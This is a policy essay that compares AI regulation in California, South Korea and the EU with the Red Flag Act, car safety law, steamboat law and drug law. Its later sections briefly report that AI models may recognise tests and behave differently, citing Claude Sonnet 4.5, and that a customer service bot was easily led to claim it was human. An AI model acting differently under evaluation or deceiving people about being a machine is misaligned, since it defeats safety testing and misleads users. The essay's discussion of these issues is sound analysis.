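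By 2023, the comparison was being applied to AI. In Asia Economy's *Not a Single Line Was Correct from ChatGPT*, a columnist asked ChatGPT in Korean to explain the Red Flag Act. It described a nonexistent Korean emergency law that let mayors issue orders during natural disasters and epidemics. Asked in English, it gave a nearly correct answer. The columnist attributed the difference to the larger amount of English data and warned that rules on data must not become a "second Red Flag Act". The columnist also wrote that Britain passed the Act to protect coachmen and carriage makers, but ChatGPT's English answer, which mentioned concern for the safety of horse-drawn carriages, was closer to the debates of 1865.

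Korean politicians share the worry about regulation. In August 2018 President Moon Jae-in attended an event on the country's two online-only banks, which had gained 7 million customers since their launch the year before, according to the FSC's *Regulatory Reform to be Pursued for Online-only Banks* (2018). In a broadcast report, Shin Se-min quoted Moon as saying that "regulations can both increase and hurt the value of new industries". Moon was not an obvious ally of big business, since many of his supporters resented the close ties between politicians and conglomerates, as Kim Yoo-chul noted in *President to push forward deregulation* (2018). The red flag story illustrates only the second half of Moon's remark, because it includes no rule that made an industry more valuable.

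South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it came into force on 22 January 2026. Many objections to it share the premises of the red flag argument without mentioning the Red Flag Act. Yoo (2026), in *Why South Korea's AI Basic Act looks unfinished on day one*, wrote that the law came out of the shock of ChatGPT and still rests on assumptions about foundation models, the large general models on which companies build other products, although AI has moved on. This is the red flag argument's objection to rules written for a technology's first, clumsy form. The Financial News editorial *World's First Implementation of AI Law* (2025) urged caution so that the law would not stifle industry. According to Mok (2026), in *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law*, the government says that a "foundation for trust" will instead help the country become a leader in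 AI.

The law's content makes the comparison look strained. Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, reports that the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and that the government will impose no fines for at least the first year. Lawmakers say 80 to 90 per cent of the Act promotes the industry. But the law makes no allowance for the size of a business, and it does not clearly define the "high-impact" systems that must meet extra duties. In a survey by Startup Alliance, 98 per cent of 101 AI start-ups said they were not ready to comply. That shows confusion and probably some expense, but the law is far less restrictive than a rule that made cars travel at walking pace. Civil society groups think it protects people too little.

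Fear may also explain less of the Korean law than people who make the red flag argument assume. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) attributes South Korea's initial move towards a broad, European-style law partly to the institutional incentives of the leading regulatory agency. If so, the officials involved had reasons to want a broad law whether or not they feared AI.

### Errors in the retellings

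Most people who use the comparison tell the history from memory or repeat one another. Emilio Kyprianou, a law student who applied the Red Flag Act to self-driving cars on an Open University blog, relies on a newspaper column by Marsden. *Boiler Wrecks* relies on the same column, which is also the only source the law review note gives for its claim about lobbying. The table below compares the common claims with the historical record.

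| Claim | Where it appears | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| The flag requirement lasted until 1896 | *Boiler Wrecks*, Kyprianou | Parliament dropped it from the national rules for England in 1878, as Kim Jong-hwa correctly says |
| Lawmakers wrote the Act for cars | Kyprianou | They wrote it for traction engines, 21 years before Benz's car |
| Red flag rules for cars applied in "both Europe and the United States" | AEI's 2024 post | The Act was British. France tolerated road tests and most races, and the Vermont and Wisconsin laws concerned steam engines |
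| The Act brought in the first numerical speed limits | *Boiler Wrecks* | The 1861 Act already had limits of 10 and 5 miles an hour |
| Carriage or railway businesses obtained the Act by lobbying | Kim Jong-hwa, Kyprianou, *Boiler Wrecks* | The sponsors presented it as a bill for farmers, and the debates give the lobbying story little support |
| Britain lost its lead to more laissez-faire countries, including Germany | *Boiler Wrecks* | German officials were hostile to cars, and Benz relied on exports |
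| Britain needed more than 70 years to close the technological gap | Kim Jong-hwa | Britain was one of the main car-producing countries by 1929 |

The date of the flag's abolition makes little difference to the argument, because the flag was not what held cars back. The mistaken claim that MPs wrote the rules for cars matters more. They wrote them for traction engines, and the trouble came later, when the same rules were applied to much lighter vehicles. If MPs had imposed such low speeds with cars in mind, they would have misjudged the technology they were regulating.

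The lesson of the Act depends on whether the lobbying story is true. If carriage owners secured the law by lobbying, it is an example of regulatory capture, and a legislator should ask who gains from an AI bill. If MPs were trying to protect people on horseback, she should ask whether the bill will still make sense in ten years. Kyprianou draws the first lesson and warns against keeping declining industries on "artificial life support", but the debates of 1865 support the second much better.

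### How a compute threshold ages

The comparison fits AI law best on obsolescence. A compute threshold is a fixed number in a field that changes every few months, and it can become outdated in two ways. Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, so capable models fall below the threshold. Cheaper computing lets smaller companies afford more operations, so the threshold begins to cover firms that nobody had in mind.

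SB 1047 was especially exposed to falling training costs because it covered only models that met both a compute threshold of 10^26 operations and a cost threshold of $100 million. *Boiler Wrecks* cites a projection by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that training with 10^26 operations would cost about $155 million in 2024 and $31 million in 2029. At a steady rate of decline, the cost would have fallen below $100 million during 2025. By 2029, $100 million would pay for roughly 3.2 × 10^26 operations, so a developer could use three times the compute threshold and still be outside the law. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold but not the cost threshold, so it could not have extended the law to models that cost less than $100 million.

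DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, is a clear example. Its training used about 3 × 10^24 operations, or 3 per cent of the threshold, and reportedly cost $6.3 million. On one test of general ability, it still beat frontier models that were only a few months older. An early draft of SB 1047 also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one above the threshold. The legislature removed that clause after pressure from technology companies, so the bill's opponents were partly responsible for its rigidity.

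New figures from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, make the 10^26 line look weak. Kaplan (2026) published some of the company's internal training data on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, used fewer than 10^26 operations. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that the largest models could still have used more.

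Anthropic supported a threshold of 10^26 training operations as a starting point when it backed California's SB 53. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on remarks by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do. The lower threshold would still not have covered DeepSeek R1, which used less than a third of 10^25 operations.

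Others think 10^25 will soon cover too much. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes the investor David Sacks asking on 17 October whether that figure was "still the frontier". He was attacking a federal bill Anthropic had drafted, and predicted it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

Sacks' complaint is the one that resembles the history of the Red Flag Act. The Act's wording stayed the same, but it became harsher over time because it came to cover new vehicles for which walking pace made no sense. SB 1047 would probably have become more lenient, as good models became cheaper to train and fell outside its scope. A law that becomes outdated in this way protects people less than they think, but it doesn't stifle an industry. Anyone who cites the 1865 Act against a compute threshold needs to say whether the threshold will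 become stricter or more lenient over time.

The history of the flag is not an argument against thresholds as such, either. The 1896 reform freed the car by exempting vehicles under three tons from the old rules, a threshold for small machines that the 1865 Act lacked. ITIF's *Korea's Basic AI Act Risks Stalling the Engine It Seeks to Build*, a 2025 column from a technology policy think tank, objects that regulating AI by computing power is like regulating aeroplanes by the size of their fuel tanks. This would be a good objection to a rule that banned every model above the line, but it has less force when the line only decides which developers must do a risk assessment, because a rough measure can be good enough for choosing what to look at more closely.

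Other measures also have faults. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before developers train it further for particular tasks. Kaplan objects that this leaves out everything a model learns in the later training. Radar Digital points to Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. Anthropic would rather test what finished models can do, and also check whether they can escape monitoring and how much of the work of building new systems AI is doing. Such tests should stay useful longer than a count of operations, but they are harder to write into a statute, and a developer can't know before training whether the law will cover its model.

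### Speed limits and deaths

The 1865 Act limited how fast the machine could go, however much money or care its maker put into it. SB 1047 set no limit on how capable a model could become or how quickly a company could develop the next one. A developer that had done its assessment and built its shutdown mechanism could have sold the most powerful model it was able to make. Complying with the bill would have taken money and perhaps some time, so its opponents had a case to make about the burden, but the Red Flag Act is a poor guide to how large that burden would have been.

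The comparison fits a more recent proposal better. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reports that California's attorney general and a state senator introduced a bill in December 2026 to slow advances in AI, and it uses the words "speed limits". Slowing development is the purpose of this bill, whereas it was at most a side effect of SB 1047. Supporters of the new bill therefore cannot answer the red flag argument by saying that they leave the technology alone. They have to argue that the benefits of slower progress outweigh the drawbacks, as MPs had to with traction engines in 1865.

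Parliament was also responding to reported deaths, whereas SB 1047 dealt mainly with catastrophes that had not happened, such as an AI model helping someone make weapons of mass destruction. Defenders of AI laws can say that the Red Flag Act was not a panic over imaginary harms. Opponents can reply that if Parliament wrote a bad rule even with accidents to learn from, California was likely to do worse with none.

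The reply has become somewhat weaker since 2024 because regulators now have incidents to study. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety rules amid alarm over "rogue AI incidents", according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, probably SB 1047.

### Whether strict countries lose the industry

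Howell's first objection to red flag laws, that people lose the benefits of a technology, would hold even if there were only one country. The claim that rivals take the industry requires an explanation of why the law would hurt domestic makers more than foreign ones. The Red Flag Act regulated the use of vehicles on British roads, which nearly closed the home market for British carmakers. The law applied equally to French cars in Britain, but French makers could also sell in France.

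SB 1047 would have regulated AI developers but not their customers. Californian companies could have bought and used AI as before, so the home market would have stayed open. The bill could have driven the industry away only by making development more expensive or legally risky in California than elsewhere. Critics predicted this, but they also complained that the bill applied too broadly outside the state. These two objections weaken each other, because the more a law still applies to a company after it leaves, the less the company gains by leaving. A developer could escape the bill entirely only by giving up whatever tied it to California, which for most would mean giving up a very large market.

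South Korea is a better place to look for the effect, since its law is in force and its companies compete with larger American and Chinese ones, but it is too early to find it there. Fines will not begin before January 2027, so a company that moved abroad in 2026 would have left to avoid paperwork and uncertainty more than punishment. South Korea is also spending heavily to keep its industry. In March 2026 the government announced 8.6 trillion won, about $5.7 billion, for research in strategic technologies, according to Lee. That will make it hard to tell how much the law, rather than the money, affects Korean AI over the next few years.

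British ministers have a different objection to national AI laws, which doesn't depend on whether the Red Flag Act held back British cars. Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, said in December 2026 that it is "not as easy" as passing a law and making the risks go away, according to *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026). He argued that Britain cannot put the brakes on the most advanced AI with domestic legislation. Here the difference between AI and traction engines favours the opponents of regulation. A traction engine frightened horses only where it was driven, so a British law could deal with it whatever other countries did. A dangerous AI model can do harm in Britain even if a company trained it on another continent. A country that restrains only its own developers may therefore bear the full burden of a strict law and get only part of the protection.

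## Warning flags, driving licences and seat belts as arguments for AI rules

Supporters of AI rules also argue from the history of road vehicles. Some defend the idea behind the red flag, that people should know when a machine is coming. Others point to later rules, such as driving tests, speed limits and seat belts, which few people now regard as attacks on the car.

### Turing's red flag

In *Turing's Red Flag*, Toby Walsh (2015), an AI researcher in Australia, proposes a law for AI based on the Red Flag Act's principle of warning the public. He agrees that the Act of 1865 restricted vehicles more than safety required, but he thinks its sentiment was good because the public had a right to a warning until society had adjusted to the machines. He named the proposed law after Alan Turing, the British mathematician who in 1950 suggested testing computers by whether they could pass for people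 in conversation.

Walsh's law would require designers to make an autonomous system "unlikely to be mistaken for anything besides an autonomous system", and the system would have to "identify itself at the start of any interaction with another agent". By autonomous he means having some freedom to act independently, as a driverless car does when it picks its own route to a destination someone else has chosen. The other agent can also be a machine. If you send a bot to buy a car, Walsh wants it to be able to distinguish a person from the dealer's bot. He compares the design rule to a 2004 Californian law requiring toy guns to be clear or brightly coloured in public so that police officers don't mistake them for real ones.

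His main example is the driverless car. A driver who knows that the car ahead is driving itself can expect it to stop at a red light, and in fog can assume that its radar shows a clear road. Walsh suggests marking such cars with special number plates or a flashing magenta light. He also complains that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, told him it could "neither confirm nor deny my current existential status" when he asked if it was a computer. He thinks online poker players would like to know if an opponent is a bot that never tires and calculates odds accurately. He calls text a grey area. The Associated Press already produced most of its reports on American company earnings by computer, and Walsh would prefer to know when he is reading one of these.

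Some people objected that it was too early to worry. Walsh replied that driverless cars were only a few years away and that people credit machines with more ability than they have. He also conceded that a machine posing as a person might make interactive fiction more engaging or, more controversially, be a better companion for an elderly person. *The Human-or-Machine Matter* (2023) raises two more possible exceptions: a show built around guessing who is human, and the testing of a system that needs people to behave as they would with another person.

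His history is unreliable in places. He repeats the story about railway interests and says the flag requirement lasted until 1896. He also notes that Britain's first speeding offence and its first motoring death, that of the pedestrian Bridget Driscoll, came in the year of the repeal. But the constable at Paddock Wood caught Arnold, the speeding driver, in January 1896, and a car killed Driscoll that August. The new Act took effect only in November, so neither event can have resulted from it. Little of this weakens his proposal, because the one idea he takes from 1865 doesn't depend on who lobbied for the Act or when it ended.

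### Disclosure rules since 2018

A disclosure rule requires a company or person to tell people when they are dealing with a machine or with something a machine has made. California passed one in 2018. The first version would have covered anyone who used an undisclosed bot intending to mislead people, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001 (Hertzberg)* (2018). It would also have given platforms with at least 50 million monthly American users 72 hours to investigate each report of such a bot.

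The final law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), is much narrower. It took effect in July 2019 and makes using a bot illegal only if someone means to deceive people about what it is, and about the content of its messages, in order to sell something or influence a vote. It does not cover a bot that poses as a lonely stranger for other purposes, and it places no duties on platforms.

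Walsh's article came before the bill, but the bill's sponsor gave other reasons for proposing it. The sponsor was worried about fake followers on social media and about bots that spread misleading news or drown out dissent. Walsh's idea reached policy discussions, since *Montreal AI Ethics Institute's Response to Scotland's AI Strategy* (2020) cites it, but this does not show that he caused any of these laws.

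A later Californian bill came closer to his proposal. *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that the bill would require every bot, whatever its purpose, to disclose what it is before any interaction and to answer truthfully if asked. The committee's examples included a customer service bot from Bland AI that testers easily got to say it was human. The bill stalled in committee in August 2025, according to the California Legislature's record, *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025).

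In September 2026 the governor signed a law that, according to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies may not present a customer service chatbot as human, and they must disclose what it is if a reasonable person would probably be misled. When a customer asks for a person, the company must try in good faith to connect them within 15 minutes, or offer an appointment within one business day. Walsh had ended his article by imagining a recorded message that announces a bot and lets the caller press 1 for a human. The right to reach a person makes the warning more useful, because the customer can act on it.

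The European Union's rule is broader. Under the current text of the AI Act, given in the European Commission's *Article 50*, companies must design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, by the first interaction at the latest, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Companies must also put machine-readable marks on synthetic text, images, audio and video. Organisations that use AI to make deepfakes, meaning realistic false images, audio or video of people, places or events, must disclose that the content is artificial.

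The dates have caused some confusion because the EU postponed other parts of the Act. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that an amending regulation in July 2026 moved the rules for most high-risk systems to December 2027, but not the disclosure rules in Article 50. Those have applied since 2 August 2026. The only exception was for companies with systems on the market before that date, which had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

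European law treats several of Walsh's cases differently from how he wanted. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* excludes exchanges between machines, so the duty to announce an AI would not apply when his car-buying bot dealt with another bot. That duty covers only a genuine two-way exchange with a person, which probably leaves out a driverless car passing other drivers. The EU has also set a rule for text, where Walsh saw a grey area. A publisher must label AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A news agency whose editors properly check its automated earnings reports therefore does not have to label them.

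Since January 2026, South Korea's AI Basic Act has required companies to tell users in advance that a product uses generative AI, and to label output that people could hardly distinguish from reality. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* says a notice on the screen may be enough inside a chatbot or game, while content that users can download or share needs a clearer label. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, the duty falls on businesses that deliver AI to the public and not on their users, such as a person who makes a fake video with someone else's service.

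Even this modest duty has proved hard to follow. In the Korean newspaper report *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*, 조 (2026) writes that the government's help desk had received 461 online queries about the Act by September 2026, 212 of them about transparency. Companies may use an invisible mark, but they must then also notify users in text or speech at least once, which removes much of the reason for choosing one. A lawyer quoted in the report thinks AI model developers should bear the duty because they are technically able to embed the mark. Parliament is considering an amendment that would divide the work between developers and the companies that use their models.

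Disclosure rules do not limit what a machine may do or how fast it may improve. The Red Flag Act of 1865 required someone to walk ahead of the engine, which held it to walking pace, whereas a line of text hardly slows a chatbot down. Disclosure rules therefore keep the Act's warning without the slowdown, which did most of the damage.

Disclosure rules can still be expensive for the seller. In a field experiment published in 2019, Xueming Luo and three colleagues had chatbots and human workers make sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. Undisclosed chatbots sold as well as proficient workers, but telling customers at the start that they were talking to a chatbot cut purchases by almost 80 per cent. Customers evidently cared whether they were talking to a machine, which is a good reason to tell them, but disclosure also led some to turn down an offer they would otherwise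 have taken from an equally competent seller.

A label also does nothing about dangers that don't depend on deception. Someone who wants an AI model's help breaking into a computer network already knows that it is a machine. For harms like that, the later history of the car is a more relevant comparison than the warning flag.

### British rules after the flag

The Motor Car Act 1903 made British owners register their cars and display number plates. It also raised the speed limit to 20 miles an hour and required drivers to have a licence, but anyone old enough could buy one for five shillings without taking a test. The police could now trace a car after an accident, and a court could take away a dangerous driver's licence. The Road Traffic Act 1934 later made tests compulsory for new drivers.

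This history is useful for AI because it shows that "licence" can mean either a place on a register or proof of competence. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had something like proof of competence in mind in May 2023, when he proposed to a US Senate committee that an agency license the most capable AI systems and enforce safety standards. A register of developers like the 1903 system would be much cheaper. Officials could use it to find out whom to question after an incident, but not whether a model was safe.

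Britain's Road Traffic Act 1930 abolished the speed limit for ordinary cars, since drivers widely ignored it, and made insurance against injuring other people compulsory. Four years later Parliament brought back a limit, of 30 miles an hour in built-up areas, which took effect in March 1935. National road casualty records begin in 1926, so they cover both of these changes but can't be used to measure the effect of the 1903 Act. The vehicle numbers and rates below are approximate.

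| Year | Road deaths in Great Britain | Motor vehicles | Deaths per 10,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1926 | 4,886 | 1.7 million | 28 |
| 1930 | 7,305 | 2.3 million | 32 |
| 1934 | 7,343 | 2.4 million | 31 |
| 1935 | 6,502 | 2.6 million | 25 |
| 1938 | 6,648 | 3.1 million | 21 |

Deaths fell by 11 per cent in 1935 although there were more vehicles, but the totals don't show how much of the fall was due to the new speed limit, because driving tests and marked pedestrian crossings were introduced at about the same time. Deaths had also fallen by 8 per cent in 1931, the first full year without a limit, when the country had a new Highway Code and was in an economic slump. Year-on-year comparisons alone would therefore suggest that both abolishing the speed limit and restoring it saved lives.

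### Seat belts and American safety law

American states had licensed drivers and set speed limits for decades before the federal government regulated the design of cars. In his 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, the lawyer Ralph Nader accused manufacturers of neglecting safety, and Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act the next year. Federal standards soon required seat belts, steering columns that give way in a crash and other protective features. Manufacturers also had to notify owners about safety defects.

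Under the Act, a manufacturer certifies that its own cars meet the standards and then sells them without needing prior government approval. The government can test cars afterwards and act against those that fail. American car law is therefore a better precedent for having AI developers assess their own models under public standards than for having a regulator approve each model first.

The United States had about 24 road deaths for every 100 million miles driven in 1921, 5.5 in 1966 and 1.1 in 2011. The rate fell by more than three quarters in the 45 years before the 1966 Act and by four fifths in the 45 years after it. Supporters of regulation can cite the later fall, but the average decline was about 3.2 per cent a year before the Act and 3.5 per cent after, so the long-run figures alone provide very little evidence that the law made a difference. Road surfaces, junctions and barriers improved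 throughout both periods, as did emergency medicine.

The law's supporters reply that progress had stopped. The death rate was about 4.9 in 1961 and rose over the next five years. Perhaps the easier improvements had run out and the law restarted the decline, but nobody can test this directly.

Studies of particular safety features give better evidence than national totals. Researchers can, for example, compare belted and unbelted people in the same car, which largely removes the effects of the road and the severity of the crash. In 2015 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the agency that sets the standards, combined such studies and estimated that vehicle safety technologies had saved about 613,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. This estimate of the technology's effect overstates the effect of the law, because manufacturers fitted some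 features before the law required them and would probably have adopted others anyway.

Seat belts also needed a second set of laws, requiring people to wear them. In the early 1980s only about one American in seven wore a belt, although new cars had come with them for well over a decade. Use rose after states began to pass these laws, starting with New York in 1984. An AI law could fail in the same way if it required developers to build in a safeguard that their customers were free to switch off.

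Some economists doubted that safety rules saved lives. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers who felt safer drove more dangerously, so that more pedestrian deaths and more crashes offset the fall in deaths inside cars. His argument was reasonable in principle, but later research has counted against it, at least for seat belts. A 2003 study of state seat belt laws by Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that the laws reduced deaths, with no significant sign that people drove more recklessly.

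### From car safety to AI

In a July 2023 essay, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates wrote that people did not ban cars after the first crash but adopted speed limits, safety standards, licences and laws against drunk driving. He expected society to manage AI's risks in a similar way. The comparison is an argument against treating every rule as another Red Flag Act, because cars became both heavily regulated and very popular.

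The history of car safety is less reassuring about timing. By the National Safety Council's count, the millionth American road death came in 1951, fifteen years before Congress regulated car design. Society learned to make cars safer from a very large number of separate accidents, none of which threatened the whole country. Learning from accidents may work for AI systems that give bad medical advice or help with fraud. It is a poor plan for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, because the first accident might do more harm than the lessons from it could prevent.

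### Driverless cars and the cost of delay

Driverless cars provide the best argument against caution in this field. Around 40,000 people die on American roads each year, most of them in crashes involving human error. If driverless cars are safer than human drivers, a rule that keeps them off the road until they are nearly perfect will lead to more deaths.

In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, modelled the effects of allowing driverless cars when they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver, compared with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. Allowing them earlier saved more lives in nearly all of the scenarios, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands more over several decades. Part of the gain came from assuming that the cars would improve faster if companies could put them on the road sooner.

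There is now evidence that such cars can be safer. A 2025 study by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, most of them at the driverless taxi company Waymo, covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would be expected to have on comparable roads. The distance was too short to conclude much about deaths alone, because human drivers would have fewer than one fatal crash over that distance at the average American rate.

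But the case for deploying driverless cars quickly depends on which company deploys them. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car made by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran her over, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended the company's permits and accused it of misrepresenting how safe its vehicles were. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country and never resumed its taxi service. A single bad launch, like a strict rule, can therefore delay the technology, and Kalra and Groves's main comparison does not account for that kind of delay.

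The investor Marc Andreessen extends the argument to AI in general. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023, he wrote that slowing AI will lead to deaths, and named car crashes and pandemics among the causes of death that it could fix. He is right that delay can kill people, and supporters of AI rules often leave this out. But the figures for driverless cars are persuasive because researchers know how often human drivers crash and can count how often the machines do. Nobody has comparable figures for a general-purpose model, whose benefits and dangers may come from different uses. A rule could also delay the dangerous uses without delaying the medical ones, or the reverse, so how many deaths it causes or prevents depends on its details.

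### Whether a general-purpose model can have a crash test

Crash tests work because cars fail in a limited number of ways. An American frontal test drives a car into a solid barrier at a set speed and measures the forces on a dummy. Real collisions vary, but enough of them resemble the test for the result to be informative. A general-purpose AI model has no typical failure to test for, because the same model may write software, advise a patient and manage a company's accounts, and it can fail differently in each task.

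Developers and outside testers check models for particular dangers, such as whether they can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. These tests are the nearest thing to a crash test, and they can give a useful warning when a model does something dangerous. A clean result is much harder to interpret, because the testers may have asked the wrong questions and customers may later give the model tools it did not have in the test.

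Rare failures are hard to measure even for driverless cars. If a car causes deaths at a rate of p per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without a death is roughly e^(−pn), which falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/p. Kalra and Susan Paddock made this calculation in 2016, using the American average at the time of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They found that a car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was at least as safe as a human driver. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

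By the same arithmetic, a model that answers a million test questions without a serious failure could still have a true failure rate as high as three in a million. At that rate, a service that handles a billion requests a day would have 3,000 serious failures daily. Even this upper limit holds only if the test resembles real use, which is harder to arrange for a chatbot than for a car on public roads.

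Unlike a car's body, a model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Car software can do the same. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel vehicles contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but AI models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it was probably being tested. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic or examine the model's internal workings, but they cannot yet rule the problem out.

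American car law never depended on testing alone, since manufacturers also recall vehicles when a defect appears after sale. AI developers who run a model on their own computers can fix a defect faster than car makers, because they can change or withdraw the model for every customer at once. They can't recall a model whose files they have published, since anyone who has downloaded a copy can keep using it.

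## Steamboats and medicines: weak first laws, strengthened after deaths

Americans had driven cars for about seventy years before Congress regulated how manufacturers built them. Congress acted sooner on steamboats, passing a law in 1838, 31 years after Robert Fulton's *Clermont* steamed up the Hudson. But the law was weak, and Congress replaced it after many more deaths. The first federal law on medicines was also weak, and Congress strengthened the rules after people died. Both cases counter the example of the Red Flag Act, because the legislators' mistake was to do too little.

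### Steamboats, 1838 to 1871

Steamboat crews raced one another for passengers, and a badly made boiler under high pressure could blow a boat apart. The federal Commissioner of Patents counted 233 explosions between 1816 and 1848 that killed about 2,560 people. One of the worst destroyed the *Moselle*, which held the record for the fastest trip between Cincinnati and St Louis. On 25 April 1838 all four of its boilers burst just after it left the dock at Cincinnati, and about 150 of its 260 to 280 passengers died or disappeared. Congress passed the first Steamboat Act ten weeks later.

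The Act required owners to obtain a certificate from an inspector appointed by the local federal judge. The inspector had to check that the hull was sound and the boilers safe, but as *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* points out, the Act didn't define "safe". It required "suitable" lifeboats but didn't say how many. Judges knew little about boilers, and many of the people who understood them were disqualified because they had money in boatbuilding. Some inspectors had doubtful credentials, and one might pass a boat that another would have refused.

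Congress could have done better with the knowledge of the time. The Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, had run experiments on boilers with Treasury money, and in 1836 it proposed a law with specific tests. Congress left out most of them and relied more on the courts, which were to presume negligence whenever a boiler burst, unless the owner could show otherwise. Officers whose misconduct killed passengers could be tried for manslaughter.

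The accidents continued, and seven disasters between December 1851 and July 1852 killed nearly 700 people. On 28 July 1852 the *Henry Clay*, which had been racing another boat down the Hudson, caught fire with about 500 passengers and two lifeboats aboard, and at least 70 people died. (*Boiler Wrecks* mistakenly calls the fire an explosion.) The boat's officers were later acquitted of manslaughter. *Boiler Wrecks* infers that the boat had a valid certificate, which would mean that an inspector had judged two lifeboats suitable for 500 people.

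Congress passed a much stricter Act 33 days after the fire. It listed the permitted boiler materials and required a hydrostatic test, in which an inspector pumps water into the boiler under pressure to see whether it holds. It also specified how many lifeboats and life preservers steamboats had to carry, and required pilots and engineers to prove their competence to get a licence. The Act banned crews from tampering with safety valves but did not ban racing.

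By one count, steamboat accidents on the western rivers killed 1,155 people from 1848 to 1852 and 224 from 1854 to 1858, a drop of about four fifths. The law probably caused much of the drop, but not all of it. Congress acted after an exceptionally bad run of accidents, so the following years would probably have been better under any law. Railways were also taking passengers from the boats, though this is unlikely to explain a drop of that size.

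The deadliest steamboat accident happened under the stricter law. On 27 April 1865 the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis with more than 2,400 people on board, though its legal capacity was 376. Most of them were Union soldiers returning from Confederate prison camps. Perhaps 1,700 people died. The crew had persuaded a reluctant boilermaker to patch a damaged boiler instead of repairing it properly, and corrupt officials stood to gain from overloading the boat. The rules already prohibited much of this, so the problem was enforcement.

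*Boiler Wrecks* blames the lack of a central regulator. That is partly right, but the 1852 Act had created a board of nine supervising inspectors who met annually to agree on rules. An 1871 Act put the system under a single head, extended licences to captains and chief mates, and gave the Steamboat Inspection Service power to make rules, inspect boats and investigate accidents.

*Boiler Wrecks* says steamboat safety needed no massive reform after this. But in June 1904 the *General Slocum* caught fire in New York's East River, and about a thousand people died, many of them children. Its life preservers were rotten, though a federal inspector had approved them a few weeks earlier. A central agency with clear rules is evidently not enough if its inspectors do not do their work.

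### Food and medicines, 1906 to 1962

The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 dealt mainly with labels. It banned adulterated products and false statements about a product's contents. It also required medicine labels to name certain dangerous ingredients, such as alcohol and opium. Companies did not have to test a medicine before selling it. The government had to find a bad product on the market and then prove its case in court.

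The courts read the Act narrowly. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled for the seller of a worthless cancer treatment, because the Act covered false statements about what was in a medicine but not about what it could cure. Congress banned false claims of a cure the next year, but the government had to prove that the seller intended to defraud. In a 1914 case about bleached flour, the Court held that the government had to show that an added substance might make the food harmful. The Act did not cover cosmetics or medical devices.

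The Meat Inspection Act, which Congress passed on the same day, was stronger. It put federal inspectors in slaughterhouses after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described filthy conditions in Chicago's meatpacking plants. The largest packers opposed inspection at first, then supported it as a way to win back customers, on condition that taxpayers paid the inspectors. According to *Boiler Wrecks*, the law in effect subsidised the large firms and imposed new costs on their smaller competitors.

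In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, as a liquid. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, and the company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity. The law did not require a safety test. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which by then enforced the 1906 Act, could seize the product only because the company had called it an "elixir", a word that implied alcohol, and it contained none.

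The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required a company to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. The FDA could block the sale, but if it did not object within a set period, normally 60 days, the company could start selling the drug.

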